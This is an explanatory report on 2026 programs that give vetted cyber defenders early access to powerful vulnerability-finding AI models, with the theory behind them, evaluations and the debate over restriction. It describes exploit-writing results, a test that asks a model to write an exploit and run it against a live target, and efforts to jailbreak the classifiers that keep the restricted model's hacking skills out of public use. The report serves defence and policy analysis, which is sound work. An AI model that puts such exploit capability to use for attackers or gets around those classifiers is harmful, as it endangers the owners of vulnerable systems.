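# Giving defenders access to powerful AI before attackers: how the programs work and whether the lead lasts

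## What it means to give defenders a head start

Differential access is a strategy in which an AI developer gives people who protect computer systems, or who guard against disease, earlier or fuller use of a powerful capability than it gives everyone else. Anthropic, the US company that develops the Claude models, adopted this strategy in April 2026. Its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found thousands of serious flaws in widely used software, including some in every major operating system and web browser, and Anthropic decided against a general release. Its announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), named eleven outside partners that would get the model, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and extended access to more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software. The recipients were to find and fix flaws in their own code and in open-source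 code before attackers had a model as good. Anthropic pledged up to $100 million in usage credits for the work.

### Basic terms

Mythos Preview is a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable AI models at a given time. Users send it requests over the internet and never hold a copy. By contrast, anyone can download an open-weight model's trained parameters, the numbers that determine how it behaves, and run it privately, so the developer cannot control who uses it. Shevlane (2022), in *Structured access*, pointed out that a user can also retrain the copy to remove its safety features, and that the developer can never take the copy back.

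A vulnerability is a flaw in software that someone can use to make it do what its owner does not want. Mythos Preview found one in OpenBSD, an operating system known for tight security, that had gone unnoticed for 27 years. An attacker could use it to crash any machine running OpenBSD just by connecting to that machine. An exploit is working code or a procedure that uses a vulnerability. In the Linux kernel, the core software of most of the world's servers, the model combined several vulnerabilities into an exploit that gave an ordinary user complete control of the machine. A patch is a change to the software that removes a vulnerability. The maintainers of OpenBSD and Linux had patched these flaws by the time Anthropic described them, but a patch protects a machine only once its owner installs it.

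Finding vulnerabilities is dual use, meaning useful for both protection and attack. A defender has to understand a flaw to patch it, and often needs an exploit to prove that the flaw is real or that the patch holds. An attacker needs the same knowledge and the same exploit. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gave the example of a user who asks a model to find vulnerabilities in "my code", which could be part of responsible repair work or preparation for a break-in. Biology has a similar problem. Shevlane noted that laboratories that print DNA to order have to screen the orders, because the product could be used for research or, in theory, for a weapon.

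Safeguards make a model refuse requests that its developer judges dangerous, or use a filter to block them. *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026), from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, shows how much a model's responses depend on how these safeguards are set. The test request was for an exploit, with documentation, for an already public flaw in React, a toolkit for building websites. The ordinary version of GPT-5.5 refused and offered safer help, such as a scanner for affected versions. The version for vetted defenders wrote the exploit but refused a follow-up request to run it against a live internet address. Only GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI gave to a smaller group, carried out that second request.

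### The definition

Differential access means shaping who can use an AI capability, when, and how fully, so that defenders gain more from it than attackers do. A defender is a person or organization that uses the capability to protect systems or people and has the authority to do so. The definition includes authority because a security test that is routine maintenance on a company's own server is an intrusion if the company runs it on someone else's server without permission.

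A program succeeds if defenders gain more than attackers do, even if attackers gain something. Defenders could find thousands of flaws and the program could still fail if attackers make better use of the same months.

In an access program, a developer or government gives chosen users access to capabilities that it withholds from the public. Many programs have access tiers, each with its own admission requirements and permitted work. Vetting means checking who an applicant is, what work they do and whether they can keep the access secure.

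Programs differ in what they give their chosen users. Glasswing's members got a stronger model than anyone outside could use. OpenAI did not intend GPT-5.5-Cyber to be much more capable than the public GPT-5.5, and trained it mainly to refuse less. Reducing refusals can make a large difference on its own. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reported that a later model, GPT-5.6-Cyber, completed 95.0% of a set of advanced requests, such as developing chains of exploits, while the general model it was built on completed 1.5%. When defenders get much the same model with fewer refusals, their lead depends on the public version's safeguards, because an attacker who gets around them has nearly everything the defender has. When the stronger model is withheld from the public, an attacker must steal it, build an equal or wait for someone else to release one.

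A developer can also share a model's results without giving defenders direct access to the model. According to Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026), business customers can have Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, scan code they own. They receive a list of findings with suggested patches, but they cannot use the scan to ask the model for an exploit.

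### How it differs from staged release, bans and disclosure

A staged release gives everyone a capability in steps, on the same schedule. OpenAI did this in 2019 with GPT-2, a model that generates text. It first published only the smaller versions, believing that they would write less convincing fake news. The delay gave the public time to adjust, but defenders got nothing that attackers didn't also get. The smaller versions were also worse at harmless tasks, which is why Shevlane called model size a very imprecise means of control.

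A blanket ban keeps the capability from defenders as well as attackers. It protects people only until someone else can build or copy the model. Defenders then face new attacks without having practiced with the tool behind them. Safeguards that treat all users alike have a milder version of this effect. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many defenders were running into high refusal rates across frontier models.

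Differential access is most easily confused with coordinated disclosure, the long-standing custom in which someone who discovers a vulnerability tells the software's vendor privately and withholds the details until a patch exists. OpenAI followed this custom after GPT-5.6-Cyber found two previously unknown vulnerabilities in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. OpenAI's researchers confirmed the findings and reported them to Google, which issued a fix. That disclosure gave Google information about particular flaws in one product, whereas an access program gives its members the means to find such flaws in any software they may examine, for as long as their access lasts.

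The programs still depend on disclosure, because their members find flaws in other people's software. For many of the vulnerabilities still open in April, Anthropic published only a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint of the details. The company can use the hash to prove later what it knew, without helping attackers in the meantime.

### Where the idea came from

The idea of giving defenders a head start begins with the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In *Existential Risks* (2002), he recommended "differential technological development", which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the hazards of others. He thought it was probably impossible to prevent the development of a feasible technology with large commercial potential. The world has many independent powers and limited surveillance, so bans get broken, and with some technologies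 a single violation could be fatal. But people can influence how fast technologies arrive and in what order. For instance, Bostrom wanted defenses against hostile nanotechnology to be in place before many independent powers had the offensive kind, and vaccines, antiviral drugs and sensors to come ahead of biological weapons.

This advice works best when a technology is clearly protective or clearly dangerous, and a model that finds software flaws is both. In a brief remark, Bostrom considered developments that advance offense and defense equally to be neutral for security, unless responsible countries make them, in which case they add to those countries' lead over potential enemies. Differential access builds on that exception, with the developer keeping the technology the same but choosing who gets it first.

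Twenty years later, Sandbrink and colleagues recast Bostrom's idea in *Differential technology development* (2022) as a principle of responsible innovation for governments and others who shape technology. They modeled it on low-emission technology, which societies have advanced ahead of its rivals because it lowers a risk that other technologies create. Both texts concern the relative timing of different technologies, and neither explains how to let one group use a technology while keeping it from another.

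Shevlane's chapter from the same year addresses that problem through structured access, which he defined as a controlled interaction between an AI system and its user, built through technical and often bureaucratic means. It has to prevent harmful use and stop the user from escaping the restrictions by modifying or reproducing the system. Like other software, a model is both information, stored in a file that people can copy, and a tool. A developer can therefore let people use the tool in limited ways without giving them the file.

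Shevlane argued that sharing only part of the information does not achieve this, because any know-how that permits the good uses also permits harmful ones. He cited DialoGPT, a Microsoft chatbot whose researchers worried about offensive output and published the model without the final piece of code it needed to produce text. Users could not run the model unless they found substitute code online, and then they could use it without restriction. A developer that keeps the model on its own servers can control its use more finely by vetting users, offering tiers of access, capping requests, watching for abuse and withdrawing a capability that turns out to be harmful. The access programs of 2026 use this arrangement.

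In *My techno-optimism* (2023), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, gave this family of ideas the slogan "d/acc", where the "d" can stand for defense, decentralization, democracy or differential. Its core is promoting technologies that favor defense and discouraging those that favor offense, an idea he traced to the literature on differential technology development. But he distrusted plans that give "a small group of people extreme and opaque power" in the hope that they use it wisely. He mostly praised defenses that anyone could have, such as open-source vaccines, cheap air-quality tests and hardened operating systems. OpenAI used the phrase "defensive acceleration" for its first access program of 2026, but any such program gives someone the power to decide who gets in, which is the kind of power Buterin objected to.

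Shevlane had partly answered a similar complaint. He wrote that open release lets each user do as they like with a model but gives nobody a say in how others use it. He thought the way to share the developer's power was to put access decisions under wider governance, through regulation or independent bodies.

*Asymmetry by Design*, a 2025 report by Ee and colleagues at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, applied the term "differential access" to AI and cybersecurity. The report describes approaches ranging from actively promoting access to denying it by default, with tighter limits as capabilities grow. It argues that developers should aim to give defenders an advantage even under the strictest approach, so secrecy alone does not count as differential access. Ee and colleagues also expected programs to work best when they serve a specific purpose, so one simple test of any announcement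 is whether it identifies the systems the program is supposed to make safer.

### The argument in five premises

Developers usually justify early access by the time it gives defenders. Anthropic says Glasswing gave them time to find and fix vulnerabilities before similar models became generally available or reached malicious actors. OpenAI wrote in February 2026 that many models with such skills, including open-weight ones, would soon be broadly available. This reasoning depends on five premises, all of which must hold for the capability in question.

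1. The capability helps both sides. Without a benefit to defenders there is no reason to give it to them, and without a benefit to attackers there is no reason to keep it from anyone. The premise would be false if, for example, the model told attackers nothing that they could not already find out with public tools.

2. The developer can control access for a time. This lead time, the period between defenders getting a capability and attackers getting a comparable one, is related to what some researchers call an adaptation buffer, the time society has to prepare before a dangerous capability spreads. A stolen copy, or an equally capable open-weight model released in the same week, would make the premise false.

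3. The developer can tell defenders from attackers. Their requests often look alike, so the developer has to rely on evidence about the person, the employer and the systems under test. The premise fails if attackers pass the checks about as easily as honest applicants do.

4. Defenders can use the time. After a model reports a flaw, somebody has to confirm it, write a patch and get the patch onto the machines that need it. If the people who do this work cannot keep up, the lead time runs out with the flaws still open, and the premise is false.

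5. The protection outlasts the lead. An installed patch still works on the day attackers obtain an equal model, whereas a monitoring service that depends on having the better model may not. The premise would be false if attackers with the same model could break into the systems that defenders had worked on as easily as if nobody had touched them.

The consequences of a failure depend on which assumption is wrong. If attackers can get around the access controls, the restrictions mainly burden the people who follow them. If the checks on applicants fail, the program itself gives attackers access. If the protection does not last, the program only delays the harm, though the delay can still help if people use it to prepare in other ways.

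### The main programs, February to October 2026

OpenAI at first tried to reach defenders widely, while Anthropic limited its rollout to about 40 organizations, as Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) reported in April. OpenAI wrote in *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) that it did not think it "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves." Anthropic considered Mythos Preview too dangerous for wide release, and organizations spent the next two months lobbying the company for access, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026).

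By October the two companies' programs looked more alike. Anthropic had replaced the single level of access in its *Cyber Verification Program* with three tiers, and let independent researchers and volunteer maintainers apply for the lowest. First releases were still tightly restricted. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* announced the company's next specialized model on November 5, and *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* (Shao, 2026) reported that the first users were a small number of approved customers.

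- February 5: OpenAI starts a pilot of Trusted Access for Cyber, which uses identity checks to open up higher-risk security work.
- April 7: Anthropic announces Project Glasswing and gives its members Claude Mythos Preview.
- April 14: OpenAI expands Trusted Access for Cyber to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, and offers GPT-5.4-Cyber to the highest tiers.
- May 7: OpenAI begins a limited preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber for defenders of critical infrastructure.
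- June 2: Anthropic adds about 150 organizations in more than 15 countries to Glasswing, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic expands AI security program to shield critical infrastructure* (2026).
- June 9: Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5 for general use, with limits on security work, and reserves Claude Mythos 5 for approved users, Axios reports.
- August 10: OpenAI divides its Daybreak program into two tiers, Blue and Red, and introduces GPT-5.6-Cyber in the Red tier.
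- August 21: Anthropic brings Mythos 5 to its code-scanning product and sets up a $35 million fund, paid in credits, for open-source security.
- October 6: Anthropic opens the three-tier Cyber Verification Program and moves Glasswing's members into its Specialized Access tier.

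## Deciding whether to restrict a capability, and how tightly

In 2025, before OpenAI and Anthropic started their access programs, Ee and colleagues published a six-step procedure for deciding how much of a model to share and with whom. They wrote it for cybersecurity.

1. Measure what the model can do. Forecasting real-world harm would take a detailed model of each threat, so Ee and colleagues suggest using skill as a stand-in for risk. They borrow a scale from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) that runs from 0, no skill, through 4, the level of a human expert, to 6, the level of a well-resourced state. The highest score in any area counts, so a model that scores 2 at one kind of work and 5 at another is a 5. The developer also has to allow for what users could add with further training or better tools.
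2. Set a goal, such as reducing the number of flaws in widely used open-source libraries.
3. Choose defenders who serve that goal, considering how much depends on them and whether they can keep the access secure.
4. Choose how tightly to restrict access, given the results of the first three steps.
5. Plan the organizational side, such as funding, support and cooperation with governments.
6. Build the technical controls, such as identity checks, filters and monitoring.

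A developer that follows this order knows the program's purpose and participants before it decides how strict to be. The model's score alone is not enough to decide this, because the same model might be a reasonable risk with the maker of an operating system but a poor one with a small business whose login details a thief could easily steal.

### Three approaches

For the fourth step Ee and colleagues offer three approaches, and they expect developers to mix them.

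Promote Access suits models with modest capabilities, roughly those that open-weight models already have. The developer lets everyone use the model and encourages defenders to adopt it, for instance with early versions or financial help. However, attackers can use the model too, and the developer has little ability to oversee or control what they do with it.

Manage Access is for medium and higher risks. Ee and colleagues give an example with three tiers. Makers of major operating systems and security products get the full model with minimal safeguards. Smaller security firms and researchers get a version that will write an exploit to prove that a flaw is real, but won't plan an attack on a particular target. Everyone else gets a version with safeguards against dual-use work. Running this takes a lot of administration and perhaps new technical methods, which can slow honest applicants. Badly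 designed tiers also widen the gap between rich and poor defenders.

Deny by Default is for extreme cases, such as a model that would give poorly resourced hackers the abilities of a state, or one that finds and exploits flaws so fast that coordinated disclosure stops working. Only a few defenders get access, after strict vetting and under constant monitoring. The main drawback, which Ee and colleagues call an "offensive overhang", is that most defenders will be unprepared if a hostile state builds or steals an equally capable model, as they would be under a blanket ban. Small firms and independent researchers cannot contribute, and the few organizations with access become valuable targets.

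### Four example schemes

Ee and colleagues also sketched four programs, each a response to a particular problem.

| Scheme | Approach | Problem | Who gets what |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Accelerator for critical infrastructure | Promote Access | Security vendors in the energy sector need time to turn a new model into a product | Many vendors and startups get early access and higher usage limits |
| B. Authorization for security researchers | Manage Access | Blanket limits on dual-use work penalize researchers who make open-source software safer | Many vetted researchers can request exploits that a filter blocks for other users |
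| C. Rapid response force | Manage Access | Attackers may exploit flaws faster than users install patches | A small group of major software and security companies gets powerful models to test code before release |
| D. Adversarial testing as a service | Deny by Default | The developer will not share the model, but others may build an equal | Very few people use the model directly; its operator runs simulated attacks for clients and reports the weaknesses |

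Each scheme has its own weak point. Scheme A needs hardly any controls, because the hard part for energy companies is getting a product to work on safety-critical equipment under heavy regulation. Scheme B depends on its filter, which has to recognize dual-use requests and resist attempts to trick it. Some members of Scheme C would be competitors, so they need ways to cooperate without revealing trade secrets, and perhaps protection from antitrust suits. Scheme D requires clients to let an outsider attack their most sensitive systems. If a government runs the service, clients may also suspect it of keeping the flaws it finds for its own use.

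The programs of 2026 resemble these sketches. OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber works much like Scheme B. Glasswing had the kind of members that Scheme C calls for, although Anthropic's policy toward everyone else was closer to Deny by Default. Anthropic's code-scanning product partly resembles Scheme D, because customers get the model's findings but cannot direct the model.

### What the tests of Mythos Preview showed

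Anthropic first let its own staff use Claude Mythos Preview widely on February 24, 2026, six weeks before it announced Glasswing. Anthropic described its tests in the system card, the developer's report on a model's abilities and risks. One test, Cybench, is a set of capture-the-flag challenges, in which the player must break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Mythos Preview solved each of the 35 challenges Anthropic ran on all ten tries, and Anthropic concluded that the test had become too easy to be informative.

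CyberGym, a harder test, contains 1,507 flaws that people had already found in real open-source projects, and the model has to reproduce each one from a general description. Mythos Preview reproduced 83% of them with one try at each, compared with 67% for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's next-best model. Because the model gets a description, the score reflects skill at confirming flaws more than at discovering them.

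Mythos Preview's clearest improvement over earlier models was in writing exploits. Opus 4.6 had found a number of crashes in Firefox 147, but turned them into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. Anthropic made this into a formal test with 50 groups of crashes and five tries at each. The model had to pick a promising crash and build an exploit that could read a secret and copy it elsewhere. Mythos Preview did this reliably, though nearly every success used the same two bugs. When Anthropic removed those bugs, it still did better than earlier models. In all, it exploited four different bugs, while Opus 4.6 could exploit only one, and not reliably. The test left out the browser's sandbox, which separates a hijacked page from the rest of the computer, so a success was not a complete attack on a Firefox user.

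AISI tested the model independently. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that it succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level capture-the-flag tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. Such tasks test one skill at a time, so AISI also used a longer test it had built, a simulated company network called The Last Ones. Taking over the network requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. It did not complete a second simulation, of an industrial control system, because it got stuck in the section made up of ordinary office computers.

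These figures may understate the capability of the model Glasswing's members received. The Decoder reported that Anthropic gave its partners a newer version, which took over the company network in six of ten attempts and was the first model to complete both simulations. AISI also capped how much text the model could process in each attempt, and performance was still improving at the cap.

However, the simulated networks had no active defenders or defensive tools, and the model was not penalized for actions that would set off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks once someone had given it access. AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended network.

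Epoch AI's later review, *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), separated skill at writing exploits from skill at finding flaws. It combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of them tests of exploit writing, into one index. On this index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months), and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was two or three months ahead. Some early comparisons had put the two models level, partly because the testers had used an older version of Mythos Preview and partly because several benchmarks were so easy that both models scored near the maximum.

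Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, was less sure that Mythos Preview was much better at finding flaws. In May 2026, the number of serious vulnerabilities from 21 notable organizations was 262% above its 2025 level. But Glasswing's credits had sharply raised spending on the search, and older models might have found many of the same flaws for that money. In curl, a heavily audited code library that other AI tools had already scanned, Mythos Preview found only one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms.

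### Why Anthropic withheld the model

Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview because its hacking skills were dual use. The company hoped to offer models of this class widely one day, but said it first needed better safeguards to detect and block the most dangerous outputs. It planned to test these safeguards on an upcoming Claude Opus model that posed less risk. It did not set a number of flaws that defenders had to fix before wider release.

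The decision was voluntary, since Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its framework for managing catastrophic risks, did not require it, according to a footnote in the system card. Under that policy, the company assessed chemical and biological weapons, models that act against their developers' intentions, and automated research, and it rated catastrophic risk as low. Outsiders therefore have no published threshold for predicting how Anthropic will handle the next model that is good at hacking. Ee and colleagues had recommended that developers write such thresholds into their safety policies, so that a given level of cyber skill triggers a particular access scheme.

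By Ee and colleagues' criteria, one could argue for something close to Deny by Default. AISI's results do not show that the model would give weak hackers the abilities of a state, because the simulated networks had no active defenders. But Anthropic had found thousands of serious flaws within weeks, and it could not describe most of them publicly until the maintainers had fixed them. That is much closer to the other extreme case, in which disclosure cannot keep up with discovery.

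### OpenAI's choice to admit thousands

A week after the Glasswing announcement, OpenAI explained why it was opening its program to thousands of people. It argued that risk depends on the user and the purpose as well as the model, so a company can allow more when it knows more about who is asking. People it approved could use existing models with fewer refusals for security education, defensive programming and vulnerability research. OpenAI wanted to base approval on objective criteria and increasingly automate it.

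Even so, not all of these thousands got the most permissive model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, which OpenAI had trained to refuse less and which can also analyze compiled programs without their source code. OpenAI released it first to a limited group of vetted vendors, organizations and researchers. It gave broader access to the version that many companies could already use in some form.

The two companies were also deciding about different models. OpenAI rated GPT-5.4 "high" in cyber capability under its own safety framework but judged that its safeguards reduced the risk enough for broad release. It expected similar safeguards to be enough for the more powerful models coming next, and it released GPT-5.5 later that month. Skeptics of Anthropic's decision have pointed out that no catastrophe followed. But GPT-5.5 came with safeguards, and in Epoch AI's index it was clearly weaker at writing exploits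 than the Mythos Preview that partners had. Its release is therefore weak evidence about what would have happened if Anthropic had offered Mythos Preview to everyone without safeguards.

### One model in two versions

In June 2026, Anthropic launched the same underlying model in two versions, the public Claude Fable 5 and the restricted Claude Mythos 5. Fable 5 has classifiers, separate AI systems that look for signs of misuse in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for attempts to extract the model's abilities to train a competitor. When a classifier flags a request, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers it and the user gets a notice. Mythos 5 runs without the cybersecurity safeguards.

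With this method, a developer no longer has to withhold a whole model because of one dangerous skill. Under the April arrangement, a company that wanted Mythos Preview for ordinary programming or financial analysis could not get it. With Fable 5, the company gets nearly the full model if its requests avoid the sensitive subjects. Anthropic reported that more than 95% of Fable sessions never involved the weaker model.

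That average covers all users, most of whom have no reason to ask about exploits. Security workers outside the program ask about the subjects the classifiers cover, so they presumably get the weaker model far more often. Anthropic acknowledged that it made the classifiers stricter than it would like so that it could release the model sooner, and that they sometimes catch harmless requests.

The classifiers also have to withstand attempts to evade them. In one set of tests they kept Fable 5 from making any progress on offensive tasks, but those tests included no such attempts. Participants in an external bug bounty then spent more than 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, a technique that defeats the safeguards across many kinds of request, but AISI made progress toward one in a brief first attempt. Anthropic thinks it probably cannot prevent universal jailbreaks completely,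 and aims to make them so slow and costly that it can detect them before anyone uses them at scale.

Someone who defeated Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers would have access to the hacking skills of Mythos 5. Anthropic accepted this risk to allow wider use, and it kept the arrangement for the next pair of models, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1.

### The test of added risk

To decide whether a high score on a hacking test justifies restricting a model, the developer also needs to ask what the model would let an attacker do that existing models do not. Anthropic asks a version of this question when it speaks of "uplift", meaning help toward serious harm that people could not have received from other sources, such as a search engine. Ee and colleagues use the same reasoning when they suggest promoting access to a model that open-weight models already match.

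Whether to restrict a capability depends heavily on which models the new one is compared with. Comparing it with the developer's previous model shows progress within the company, but attackers can use other companies' models. The better comparison is with the strongest model an attacker can use for the same work, whether that is an open-weight model or a public one whose safeguards the attacker can get around. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, a study of Glasswing from November 2026, gives scores from one such test: 57.2 for Mythos Preview, 40.7 for GPT-5.5 and 38.1 for Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's best public model at the time. The study notes that the public versions of the two weaker models restrict high-risk requests, so an ordinary attacker would have got less out of them than the scores suggest.

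The decision also depends on which attackers the developer has in mind. In Help Net Security's *Who pays when you gate cyber-capable AI models?*, Jaya Baloo, the operations and security chief of the security company AISLE, gave the best case for restriction, which is that a model packs years of expertise into a simple interface and so lets many more people carry out sophisticated attacks. She said elite state hackers would gain little because they already have advanced abilities.

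### Whether smaller models find the same flaws

If cheap open-weight models could do what Mythos Preview did, the added risk from releasing it would be small. Soon after the Glasswing announcement, Stanislav Fort reported a test of this in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*. Fort founded AISLE, which runs its own AI system for finding and fixing flaws and so has a commercial interest in the answer. He isolated the relevant code from vulnerabilities that Anthropic had showcased and gave it to small or inexpensive models. All eight that he tried recognized a serious 17-year-old flaw in the FreeBSD operating system, including a model that cost $0.11 per million tokens (the fragments of text by which companies bill). One small open-weight model also worked out the 27-year-old OpenBSD flaw in full, though another labeled the same code safe.

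Fort acknowledged that the tested models received the flawed function itself, often with hints about what to consider, whereas Mythos Preview had to search whole projects. The tested models also raised false alarms. After a reader's challenge, Fort gave them the FreeBSD function with the flaw repaired, and only one model correctly labeled it safe in all three tries. Three others labeled it vulnerable every time. A model like that would overwhelm its users with false reports if they ran it over thousands of functions.

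He argued that a good surrounding system can narrow the search and filter out errors, so that many cheap models looking everywhere would find more flaws than a single brilliant model that has to guess where to look. AISLE's later *System Over Model* tested six models on both flawed and patched code inside such a system and found some small open-weight models surprisingly good at the task.

David and Gervais (2026), in *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery*, gave the models less help. They chose six flaws publicly linked to Mythos Preview and gave three models the complete source file or files for each, about 500 to 4,500 lines, without saying what was wrong. Each model had three tries at each flaw. GPT-5.5 found the right flaw in 5 of 18 tries, a Claude model in 1 and the open-weight Kimi K2 in none. Kimi K2 had spotted the FreeBSD flaw every time in Fort's test, but it missed the flaw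 in all three tries when it had to search two files totaling nearly 3,000 lines. In most failed tries, the model reported a plausible flaw elsewhere in the file.

This experiment probably understates what public models could do in April. Each stage of an attempt lasted at most 15 minutes, while Anthropic's own process used many parallel workers and repeated attempts. David and Gervais also label the Claude model "Opus 4.7", but the identifier they list belongs to Claude Opus 4, from May 2025, so its result doesn't show what the public Claude models of 2026 could do.

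Broader evidence also indicates that finding flaws did not depend on Mythos Preview. Lbath, Suri and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, collected more than 50,000 sources and rated AI systems by how much of the work they could do on real software without human help. By October 2025, systems could find, confirm and patch flaws on their own. Within months, open-weight models could find and confirm flaws with comparable independence. The ratings also account for how often the results are correct, but two systems with the same rating may still differ in how many flaws they find and at what cost.

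The gap between Mythos Preview and the smaller models is wider for writing exploits. To take over a FreeBSD machine, Mythos Preview had to send more than 1,000 bytes of instructions through a flaw that accepted about 304 at a time, so it split them across 15 requests. Fort gave the smaller models the same problem, and none thought of that solution. Several proposed others that looked plausible, but he did not run them. He accepted that exploit writing may depend more on the strongest models, but argued that defenders need it less often than they need to find and fix flaws.

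Together with Epoch AI's index, these studies suggest that in April 2026 Mythos Preview would have let attackers do much more with known flaws, but it is uncertain how much it would have helped them find new ones.

### The objection that restriction handicaps defenders

Baloo argues that restricting a capability hurts defenders more than attackers. She thinks policymakers wrongly assume that the two start from similar positions, when defenders are short of time, people and tools, and attackers rarely have to worry about budgets or purchasing rules. She cites the export controls on encryption in the 1990s, which in her view mainly delayed defenders. She would judge any tool by whether its total benefit to defenders outweighs the advantage it gives attackers.

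The R Street Institute, a free-market US think tank, made a similar case in the summer of 2026. In its example, a bank and an attacker have the same advanced model. The bank has the advantage because it can scan its own source code and fix a hole permanently, while the attacker can only use holes that are still open. Restricting the model takes this advantage away from every bank that is not on the approved list, while attackers keep using open-weight models. R Street also complained that the early programs favored large, well-known companies, and that a federal order against foreign users of Fable and Mythos had ended up shutting out everyone.

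Much of the evidence for this case comes from one company, AISLE, which employs both Baloo and Fort. R Street relies on Fort's test to show that open-weight models can compete with Mythos Preview. It repeats his finding that all eight models detected the FreeBSD flaw but does not mention the false alarms on the repaired code.

The argument also depends on open-weight models being good enough for attackers but not for defenders. If these models can do what Mythos Preview does, a bank outside Glasswing can use them and loses little by being excluded. If Mythos Preview is much better, exclusion hurts the bank a lot, but a general release would also help attackers a lot. The argument then comes down to whether defenders would make better use of the same model than attackers would, which is the point of R Street's bank example.

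The example works best for code that the bank wrote and keeps private. But a bank also runs operating systems, browsers and libraries from elsewhere. Attackers can examine open-source code as easily as the bank can, and the bank often has to wait for someone else to supply the patch. Lbath and colleagues note that even once a patch exists for the programs on employees' computers, it can take more than six months to reach 90% of a company's machines. A general release in April would have let attackers search for flaws while vendors were still writing patches and customers were still installing them. Epoch AI expected that if Mythos-level skills became widely available, patching would have to be much faster to prevent a large rise in successful attacks. Baloo herself grants that restrictions can slow the spread of a capability and raise its cost, even if they don't stop the most determined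 attackers.

Public records do not settle the dispute. Lbath and colleagues found that the number of disclosed vulnerabilities more than doubled in 2026, but the time from disclosure to attack had not noticeably changed. Restriction may have kept attackers from speeding up, or they might have made little use of a stronger model in so short a time even with access to it.

The objection is strongest against safeguards that restrict tasks open-weight models already do well. An attacker who is refused can switch to one of those models, but a hospital's security team may have to stay with a supplier the hospital has approved. The added-risk test supports looser limits on explaining and confirming known kinds of flaw than on writing exploits or attacking live systems. A developer has to repeat the test whenever a stronger open-weight model appears.

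## Choosing who gets access first

A developer that withholds a capability from the public has to choose which defenders get it first. Ee and colleagues point out that the program's goal narrows the list only if it is specific. A goal such as reducing flaws in open-source software could justify admitting almost anyone who works on that software. If the developer wants to catch flaws while people are still writing the code, it should choose programmers and the companies that make their tools. If it wants to fix flaws in software already in use, researchers who can examine many projects are a better choice.

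### Criticality and maturity

Ee and colleagues then rank candidates by criticality and maturity. Criticality is how much others depend on an organization, either because its products are central to computing and cybersecurity or because it keeps an essential service running. A developer can estimate this from the organization's market share, its number of users, and the businesses and governments that rely on it for sensitive work. Maturity is how safely and readily the organization could use the capability. A mature organization has a good security record and enough skilled staff to adopt a new AI tool.

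Ee and colleagues would admit only organizations with no history of malicious behavior or major regulatory violations. Members should be able to oversee how their staff use the model and have a record of resolving security incidents. Among the candidates that meet these standards, Ee and colleagues single out three types.

Keystone defenders, which are both critical and mature, include the makers of operating systems, cloud providers, large security companies and government cybersecurity agencies. Apple has more than 2 billion active devices, and the security company CrowdStrike protects about 60% of the Fortune 500, so an improvement at either reaches a huge number of people. Failures also spread widely. When attackers hid malicious code in an update from SolarWinds, which makes network management software, the update reached about 18,000 organizations. Ee and colleagues expect keystone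 defenders to adopt AI for their own commercial reasons, though perhaps later than attackers do.

Low-maturity critical actors run essential services but would struggle to use a frontier model. Many operators of power grids, pipelines and water systems have control equipment that is decades old and deliberately cut off from the internet. They also face strict regulation and often have no AI specialists. A strict maturity requirement would exclude many of these operators, but Ee and colleagues put them in the top priority group along with keystone defenders and propose reaching them through their suppliers, such as equipment makers and firms that monitor industrial networks. The suppliers would handle the model and give the operators a product they can use.

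Ee and colleagues give second priority to force multipliers, such as independent security researchers, universities and nonprofit research centers like MITRE. These are less critical, but their work protects many others. They are hard to oversee because they are numerous and scattered, so they would probably be among the first to lose access if a model became much more dangerous. A developer could keep more of them in the program by having them work in a supervised virtual laboratory.

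### Reach and consequence

A developer can rank critical organizations by reach, meaning how many systems depend on them, or by consequence, meaning how much harm follows if one fails. Linux, for example, has wide reach, with about 63% of the market for server operating systems, so one patch can protect machines whose owners don't know about the access program.

A breach at a water utility in Aliquippa, Pennsylvania, illustrates why the consequences of an attack matter in choosing who gets access first. The Foundation for American Innovation's *America's Sewer Systems are Surprisingly Vulnerable to Cyber Attacks* describes how hackers linked to Iran's Revolutionary Guard got into a station that regulated water pressure for two small rural townships. They had searched the internet for a particular model of industrial computer still on its factory settings, and logged in with the default password,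 1111. The search turned up at least 11 American targets, including a brewery and an aquatics center.

The Aliquippa station would rank near the bottom of any list based on reach. It has a stronger claim if priority depends on the consequences of an attack, because residents cannot easily switch to another water supply. But a model that finds hidden software flaws would not have helped much, since the station needed someone to change the password. Ee and colleagues review five attacks on critical infrastructure. Three of them, including the 2021 attack on the Colonial Pipeline, also involved no major software vulnerability, and the other two were mostly due to poor configuration. For such operators, they recommend simpler products first, such as tools that list every connected device and flag unusual traffic.

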